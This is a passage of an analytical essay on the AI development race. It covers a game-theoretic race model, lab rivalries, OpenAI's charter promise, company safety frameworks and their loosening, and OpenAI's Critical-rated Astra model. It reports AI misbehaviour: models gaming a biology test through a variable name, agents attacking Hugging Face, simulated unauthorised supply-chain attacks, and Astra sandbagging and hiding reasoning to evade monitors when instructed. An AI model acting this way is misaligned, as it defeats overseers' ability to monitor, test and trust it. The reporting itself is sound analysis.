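The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ is at least *en*, the teams choose full safety. With five teams, µ = 2 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. With two teams and the same values of µ and *e*, the risk is zero.

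In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, *x*, but not its rivals'. The same balancing gives *e*(*n* − 1)*s* = *x*(1 − *s*′), where *s*′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The *s*′ term appears because slightly stronger rivals are also slightly more careful, which makes them easier to overtake. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

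The most capable team always wins, and its capability averages µ*n*/(*n* + 1). For two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, that average is 4/3. Dividing it by *en* − *e* + 1, which is 2 here, gives an average safety of 2/3 and a 33 per cent risk of disaster.

In the final case, information is public, so every team knows every team's capability. If the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ, the second team can overtake only by setting its safety at least Δ below the leader's level, *s*. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/*e*. The leader chooses exactly that level, or full safety if its lead is larger than *e*.

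For two teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the average lead is 2/3. But a lead above 1 adds no extra safety, so average safety is only about 58 per cent and the risk is 42 per cent.

| Risk of disaster | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

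### Why knowing more can be dangerous

A team that knows nothing about its capability has to consider that it may already be ahead, in which case cutting corners would be a pointless risk. A team that knows it is weak has less to lose by cutting corners, because it will rarely win otherwise. If all the teams happen to be weak, one that cut corners wins. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races, because a leader with a rival just behind it has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

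Public information is sometimes safer than private information, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose µ = 1, *e* = 0.5 and two teams have capabilities of 0.6 and 0.3. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of 0.4. If it can also see the other team's capability, it chooses 0.6. Seeing the gap helps when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot compared with ability, because the second team is not desperate enough to take a huge risk to catch up. Even then, teams are safest when they know nobody's capability, including their own.

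Armstrong and colleagues thought ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now have a much better idea of where they stand. They publish test results with most new models, and OpenAI has published perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, this knowledge moves companies away from the safest case. But they also pointed out that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement.

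### What the model recommends, and what it leaves out

The main advice was to have fewer teams and less enmity. In the no-information example, merging five teams into two cuts the risk from 60 per cent to zero. For two teams with µ = 2, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33 to 19 per cent with private information, and from 42 to 23 per cent with public information. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could reduce enmity by sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or forming joint projects. They also favoured technical approaches in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

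The advice to have fewer teams has an exception. With private information and a high µ, only weak teams take risks, and extra teams make a weak winner less likely. If µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues still thought splitting teams up would be useful only in very specific situations.

Nobody has measured µ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes a single finish line, whereas companies have released a long series of AI models and can learn from each other's accidents. It also assumes that every team has the same enmity towards every other team and knows exactly how much its precautions improve safety. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that a fuller model could include unequal enmity, uncertain information and gradual change.

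Two of the model's omissions matter more for judging what happened next. It contains no dates, so it leaves out the harm a race does by giving everyone less time to learn how to make AI safe. It also leaves out the possibility that precautions help a team win. Brundage had raised a similar objection to Bostrom's account of the race, arguing that customers might reward safer companies.

### How the number of competitors grew

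The number of serious competitors rose after 2013, and concern about the existing ones was often the reason.

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk said in July 2026 that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI. He now thinks backing OpenAI sped up the race, partly because some of its staff later left to found Anthropic.

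OpenAI's founding exposed a conflict within the early advice. Bostrom wanted developers to avoid a race and to share the benefits of superintelligence with everyone. A single merged project is the safest arrangement in the 2013 model, but it puts enormous power in a few hands. Anyone who feared that concentration of power more than a race had a good reason to start a rival project.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk says they had lost trust in the leadership of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Amodei wrote in private notes at OpenAI that "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," according to Tech Brew's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation. His public explanation is that a company that built AI carefully could make the whole industry safer.

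Musk left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with his role at Tesla. In 2023 he founded xAI as a for-profit competitor (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). He said at the time that he wanted to offer a third option besides Google and OpenAI. He also argued that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to wipe out humans, because it would find them interesting.

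Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence followed in 2024. A year later Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers from its competitors with very large pay offers. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and its chief executive, left to join Meta. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence", and contrasted this with companies that he said wanted to direct superintelligence centrally. Meta also had an obvious business reason to compete.

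Much of this looks like enmity in the model's sense, which is only a team's belief that a rival's success would be bad. A team can believe this out of concern for humanity. Warnings that the first superintelligence might decide the whole future could therefore make a race worse, because they gave each founder a stronger reason to stop the wrong people from winning.

It is harder to say how much difference the new companies made. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. Murgia (2026), in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, likewise blames their split for a "race-like dynamic" towards more powerful models. Musk is not a neutral witness, since he owns a competitor and sued OpenAI. But the claim that the split sped up AI development is plausible,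 given how directly ChatGPT's release affected Anthropic's decision to release Claude. There might well have been a race anyway, since Google, Meta and several Chinese companies had the money and the commercial motive to build powerful AI.

Mergers did little to reduce the number of competitors. Google combined its two main AI laboratories in April 2023, but they already had the same owner, and Google said the merger would speed up its progress. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic. The companies did not merge, and Altman returned within days.

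### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates to April 2018, includes a possible way out of a race. In it, OpenAI says it is concerned about late-stage AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

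In the 2013 model, this promise would be powerful. If OpenAI and one rival were the only teams, keeping it would leave a single project with no competitive reason to cut corners. If other companies believed the promise, it might reduce enmity even without being used, since a company willing to help a rival presumably doesn't regard the rival's success as a disaster.

OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a "value-aligned", "safety-conscious" rival that is going to build AGI first, but there were reasons to doubt this promise from the start. The charter does not define either term, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival qualifies. The promise is also hard to apply when two companies are level, because neither is clearly going to finish first. In all other situations, OpenAI was committed to staying near the front of the race, since the charter says it must be at the cutting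 edge of AI capabilities because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence.

Tech Brew reports that Amodei, then at OpenAI, argued for the clause and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger. This account is second-hand and rests on the notes of someone who later founded a rival company. If it is right, within about a year of making the promise, OpenAI had given an investor the power to block one of the main ways of keeping it.

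OpenAI continued to cite the promise in public. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which it published in February 2023, mentions the promise as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. In its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI agreed that the new corporation would publish the charter, which the agreement says describes the principles the corporation will use to carry out its mission. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the change, welcomed this as a renewal of the promise. The statement quotes a lawyer for Delaware's attorney general, who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But it also points out that the promise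 does not legally bind the corporation, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation.

OpenAI has since put forward other principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), from April, lists five, and none includes a promise to stop competing. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to give up its own project for someone else's. In June, OpenAI (2026) said these five principles guide its work. The charter was still on its website that month.

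In September the campaign asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it still stood by its promise to stop competing, and what it had done to prepare to keep it (Not For Private Gain, 2026). On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that, from a commercial perspective, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. That argument is close to the reason Musk gives for founding the company, but it is in tension with the promise.

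There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the promise, and it could reasonably reply that no rival has clearly met the conditions. But it is no longer far-fetched that one could. OpenAI has set a target date for automating AI research, and Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-minded, has models at least as strong as OpenAI's. If OpenAI believes its timetable, it should be able to explain what evidence would lead it to assist Anthropic. For now the promise is written policy, the second grade of uptake, and there is no sign that OpenAI has prepared to carry it out.

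### Can a careful leader pull the others upward?

Anthropic's founders also had an answer to the charge that they were adding to the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls it the "Race to the Top". He says this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to make other companies adopt them, not building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. He argues that rivals can copy published safety techniques, and that good practices attract talented staff, so other companies have to match them. Publishing detailed risk analyses, he adds, also helps the public oversee the industry.

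Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. He says many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media.

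This mechanism is believable because companies compete fiercely for a small number of AI researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and a rival that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, also suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think they should, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he still thinks the effects are usually good.

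Safety frameworks are a somewhat better test, because outsiders can see who published one and when. Anthropic published its policy linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This fits Amodei's account, but the British government had also asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only pressure on them.

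Amodei admits "a real tension" in the strategy. A company influences its rivals more when it is ahead, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. An extension of the 2013 model can illustrate part of the problem. Suppose that precautions attract enough staff and customers to recover half the speed a team loses by taking them. A team's score is then *c* − *s*/2, and teams with no information choose twice the level of safety, up to the maximum of 1. For five teams with µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 60 to 20 per cent. But if the careful leader's success also draws five more teams into the race, the risk returns to 60 per cent.

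Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to "the top", and drawing other companies into both. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he thinks persuading others to match them does little to make up for reaching superintelligence sooner. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its good influence while doing less to speed up its rivals.

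Amodei could reply that a company in second place has less influence, and he says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that in other cases circumstances leave it no choice. The disagreement depends largely on how good the industry's safety practices need to be. If Anthropic's practices are nearly good enough, spreading them could be worth speeding up AI development somewhat. If nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, having other companies copy the best one does not solve the problem, and the lost time matters more.

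Amodei no longer relies only on setting an example. He still believes in the race to the top, but in the same essay he calls for the industry to slow down and for legislation to limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI.

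## What became of the rule to stop at danger signs?

The safety frameworks that spread from Anthropic to its rivals are the industry's nearest equivalent to Bostrom's tripwires, tests that would shut a system down if they detected danger. Each sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company is supposed to strengthen its safeguards or stop.

Tripwires could detect misconduct, such as an attempt to connect to the internet, as well as ability. Frameworks mostly measure ability in advance, with good reason. A model that never misbehaves can still help a terrorist make a weapon, and by the time a very capable system misbehaves, it may be too late to correct it. But a tripwire stops the system automatically, while under a framework, staff write a report and executives decide what to do.

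### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example. It has five steps:

1. OpenAI describes a catastrophe and works out what a model would have to be able to do to make it more likely. It considers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold, for models that make an existing danger much worse, and a "Critical" one, for models that create a new kind of danger.
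2. Before release, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might get past the refusals. A score fixed in advance serves as a warning that the model may have reached a threshold.
3. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the scores with other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold.
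4. If it has, staff must show that their safeguards reduce the risk enough. A High model needs these safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them while OpenAI is still developing it.
5. If the safeguards fall short, OpenAI should not release the model. At Critical, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

OpenAI's top leadership can reject the committee's advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions.

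The second and third steps are harder than they sound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of 322 questions about virology experiments, in which a model gets credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22 per cent. OpenAI set its warning score at 31 per cent, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get, and Astra scored 56 per cent. Astra passed the warning score in three of four such tests once OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, so the company treated it as High in biology. But two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative. OpenAI retired another biology test partly because some early versions of the model had used the name of a variable to work out how many answers were correct.

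Judgment matters even more for AI research, the ability that would drive Good's intelligence explosion. OpenAI rates a model High in this area if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. In September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra below that level. Astra had scored 78 per cent, below the warning score, on a test built from 41 real bugs that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. But OpenAI also said that it already had its automated research intern by then. Both statements can be true, because an intern is less skilled than a mid-career engineer, but outsiders can't easily tell how close Astra came to High.

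### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Its central promise, quoted by PC Gamer, was that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's models advanced beyond the company's ability to follow the safety procedures. Anthropic described the safeguards for the nearest levels in detail but left the later ones largely undefined.

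The policy did push Anthropic to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, according to the company's announcement of the policy's 2026 revision (Anthropic, 2026). The company switched on these safeguards, the third level under the policy, in May 2025, and considers the burden reasonable.

Anthropic's compliance was good but imperfect, according to its own history of the policy (2026). A review in 2024 found that the company had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied the third level, it made what it called a minor revision to that level's security standard, which no longer required protection against sophisticated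 insiders.

Anthropic made the major revision in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It admitted this situation had not yet arisen.

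Anthropic also said that thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company. For example, a report from the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic had hoped governments would help by this point, but they had moved slowly.

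The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It sets public goals for safety, which Anthropic says are not "hard commitments", and requires a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

Some promises to delay survive, but they depend on competitors. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes one that applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". Similarly, the leader in the 2013 model of the race takes only as much care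 as its lead allows.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. The person who led the rewrite defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post argues that it had been too easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause unilaterally, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for this. It also says that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work.

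The first part of that defence is weak, because the original policy said Anthropic would be required to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, also describes this as a commitment. The argument about competitors is better, since a pause by one company might achieve little, but Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. Anthropic says it chose to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it withdrew the promise before keeping it could become difficult. The safeguards were carried out, which is the third grade of uptake, but the unconditional pause never got beyond written policy.

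### OpenAI and Google DeepMind leave themselves room

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, summarises it as limiting development and deployment according to a model's level of risk. OpenAI said that it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI dropped the "medium" category and said it might release models rated High if they had adequate safeguards. The 2023 limit already applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it looks.

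A new clause about rivals mattered more. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

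OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, choosing to handle political manipulation through its usage rules. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

Google DeepMind's promise was looser from the start. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, the company said that if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, it would pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. The February 2025 version said only that the company's response might include a pause. It added that the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether the rest of the field adopted them too.

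METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the common features of companies' policies. But all three of these companies now have some form of exception based on what their competitors do. Anthropic retreated the furthest because its original promise was the firmest.

### OpenAI's first Critical model

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its halting rule for the first time. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

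OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). In the most demanding tests, its experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. The model broke through a web browser's protections in 29 hours. That version turned out to lack some security features, so the experts asked Astra to attack the official release, which it did successfully in another 12 hours. It also found a way to turn an ordinary user's access to a well-protected operating system into full control.

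Early outside evidence was more mixed. The security firm Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 39 per cent of its "hard" challenges, compared with 17 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges, and the firm saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

Stronger support came in December, when the UK's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Both models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, unaided, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The test had no active defenders, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a set-up error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, the institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. By then OpenAI had been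 selling GPT-6 Astra for three months.

The table compares OpenAI's conduct with its own rules.

| Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI should | In August and September 2026, OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and continued work that did |
| Protect a Critical model during development, whether or not it plans a release | Isolated its test environments, encrypted copies of the model and monitored all Astra work involving tools |
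| Expect to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Said on 18 August that it would revise the framework, then rated Astra under the existing thresholds on 1 September |
| Release the model only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Decided that they did, and announced the release on 3 September |

OpenAI slowed down more than this might suggest, though partly for another reason. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused some training for two weeks. It then held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI said the security work was very costly and delayed its research. Monitoring alone increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about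 a fifth. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this could be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on how one reads it. The company could argue that in early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and that it had adequate safeguards in place by the time it confirmed the rating, so the duty to halt never fully applied. But the framework also calls for extreme caution with models that OpenAI only expects to reach Critical. OpenAI's three announcements before the release describe many safeguards but do not set out a general standard for the Critical level that outsiders could check them against. In effect, OpenAI chose the standard after it had the model and judged for itself whether it had met it.

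The release came 27 days after the first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era"* (2026) reports that OpenAI started with a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying customers within days. OpenAI therefore followed part of its halting rule despite a real disadvantage to itself, while competing closely with Anthropic. That puts it partway to the fourth grade of uptake, although a delay of a few weeks is only weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long one.

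Later evidence also raised some doubt about the judgment that Astra was safe enough. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did. But on 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had already amended its system card to warn that finding no failures in its tests did not show that Astra was reliable in other settings.

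### Something like a real tripwire

The monitoring that OpenAI expanded in August is closer to Bostrom's idea than the thresholds are. Detectors check the model's internal activity each time it produces a fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators, which look for problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. When people use Astra in OpenAI's products, a similar system examines the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end many conversations without waiting for a person.

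Bostrom's warning that a system might behave differently if it expected people to examine it is already a practical concern. OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes do the same with sabotage. OpenAI stresses that these results mostly come from tests in which it asked the model to hide. Customers' tasks are also monitored while the model works, so a harmful action can happen before the monitoring system intervenes.

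### Did companies keep their promises?

Experts widely agreed on the basic precautions before most companies had frameworks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett et al., 2023) surveyed 92 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what the companies should do, and 51 replied. Some 98 per cent of respondents at least somewhat agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test models for dangerous capabilities, have testers attack them, allow outside audits and restrict how people use the models. The people who replied may have been unusually sympathetic. Their agreement counts as public endorsement, the first grade of uptake, and did not commit any company to acting on it.

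Companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and others joined later. The commitments included publishing reports on new models, testing models before release and protecting the trained parameters from theft. Wang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric, using public information. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model parameters, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero.

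Those zeros show that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept this promise. Some of the 11 companies may still have had good security, because a company that protected its models but published nothing about it would also score badly.

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, made commitments that went further. They agreed to publish safety frameworks and set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 revision is hard to reconcile with that promise, although each company sets its own thresholds and so has much control over when the promise applies.

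Companies mostly report on these commitments themselves. In an update before the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it remained committed to them and pointed to its Preparedness Framework as evidence. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best existing practices from all 12 would have scored 52 per cent. The low scores partly reflect a high standard. They are also based on what companies had written, which may be better or worse than what they do.

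The AI Safety Index covers conduct as well as policies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collects evidence about each company, and a panel of independent experts uses it to grade them. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI, Meta and DeepSeek, got a D or slightly worse. No company did better than a D on existential safety, which includes having a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people. The grades depend on the panel's judgment and on how much companies disclose. They predate both Anthropic's revision and the release of Astra.

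None of these scores shows whether a company followed its own framework for a particular model. That question came up in February 2026, when a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments, and possibly a new California law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was confident it had complied. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which handles such checks, in July, but according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the company says the team still exists.

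Anthropic has promised to commission an outside review about once a year. The review will check whether the company followed the main procedures in its policy, not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

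## Has anyone slowed the building of more capable AI?

A capability threshold applies only to one company's models, so every company could follow its own framework while the field as a whole sped up. Most early writers declined to make the larger request that the whole field slow down, and the leading companies took it up only in 2026.

### Why few people asked for delay

Sotala and Yampolskiy judged a ban on AGI research unworkable, partly because AI projects are easy to hide. The developers who obeyed would probably be the careful ones, so if only some obeyed, careless developers might get ahead.

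Others worried that a pause would let unused hardware pile up, which they called an overhang. If developers stopped training for three years while the computing power that a dollar buys grew by 40 per cent a year, the same budget would then buy about 2.7 times as much, and they could use all of it in their first training run. A halt could therefore replace several small steps with one large one. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI similarly suggested that building AGI sooner might make the transition more gradual because there would be less spare computing power.

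The overhang argument depends on chipmakers continuing to expand production for customers who were not allowed to use the chips. AI developers are now among the biggest buyers, so a long halt would probably slow that expansion too. The argument also fits poorly with OpenAI's later conduct. In January 2025 the company and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres, which adds to the computing power available for any later jump in AI capability.

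Katja Grace, who had run the reading group on Bostrom's book, complained in December 2022 that people who feared AI might kill everyone had hardly considered slowing its development. She pointed out that societies have held back from other technologies with obvious uses, such as human cloning and geoengineering.

### How fast AI was growing

By outside estimates, training the image-recognition network AlexNet took about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations in 2012. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> in 2020, and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is a 40-million-fold increase in about a decade, or roughly fivefold a year.

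Developers also learned to get more from each operation. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, start from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. If that gain simply multiplies the growth in computing power, developers in 2023 were training with the equivalent of nearly a trillion times as much computing power as in 2012. But when they removed the main innovations one by one from small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute much of the rest to the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage grows with model size. If they are right, algorithmic progress is hard to separate from growth in computing power.

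Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) on 4 December. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, explains that Kaplan thinks recent gains have come mainly from algorithmic progress. He expects that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run. He still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, artificial training data and reinforcement learning.

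California's and New York's frontier AI laws begin to apply at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and most of the year's Claude models fall below that threshold. This matters for anyone who wants to slow AI by limiting training runs. Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10<sup>25</sup>.

Meanwhile, AI progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index, which combines many tests, grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Growth sped up in April 2024, roughly when companies began training models to reason at length.

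### Who asked for a slowdown?

The Future of Life Institute made the first prominent request for a slowdown in March 2023, a week after the release of GPT-4. Its open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

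No leading company announced a pause. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he thought the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Musk founded xAI that year. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little, and called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It did not ask anyone to slow down. That September, *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. All of them would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions. The frameworks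 that companies adopted do not oblige them to respond to a dangerous result at a rival company.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people could do it safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Waiting until the scientific problem is solved is much closer to the advice of the early 2010s than a six-month pause.

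In November 2025, MIRI's researchers published a draft treaty for such a prohibition. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Inspectors would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. The training limit is about a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4, so companies could not build stronger models in the usual way, though they could keep using existing ones.

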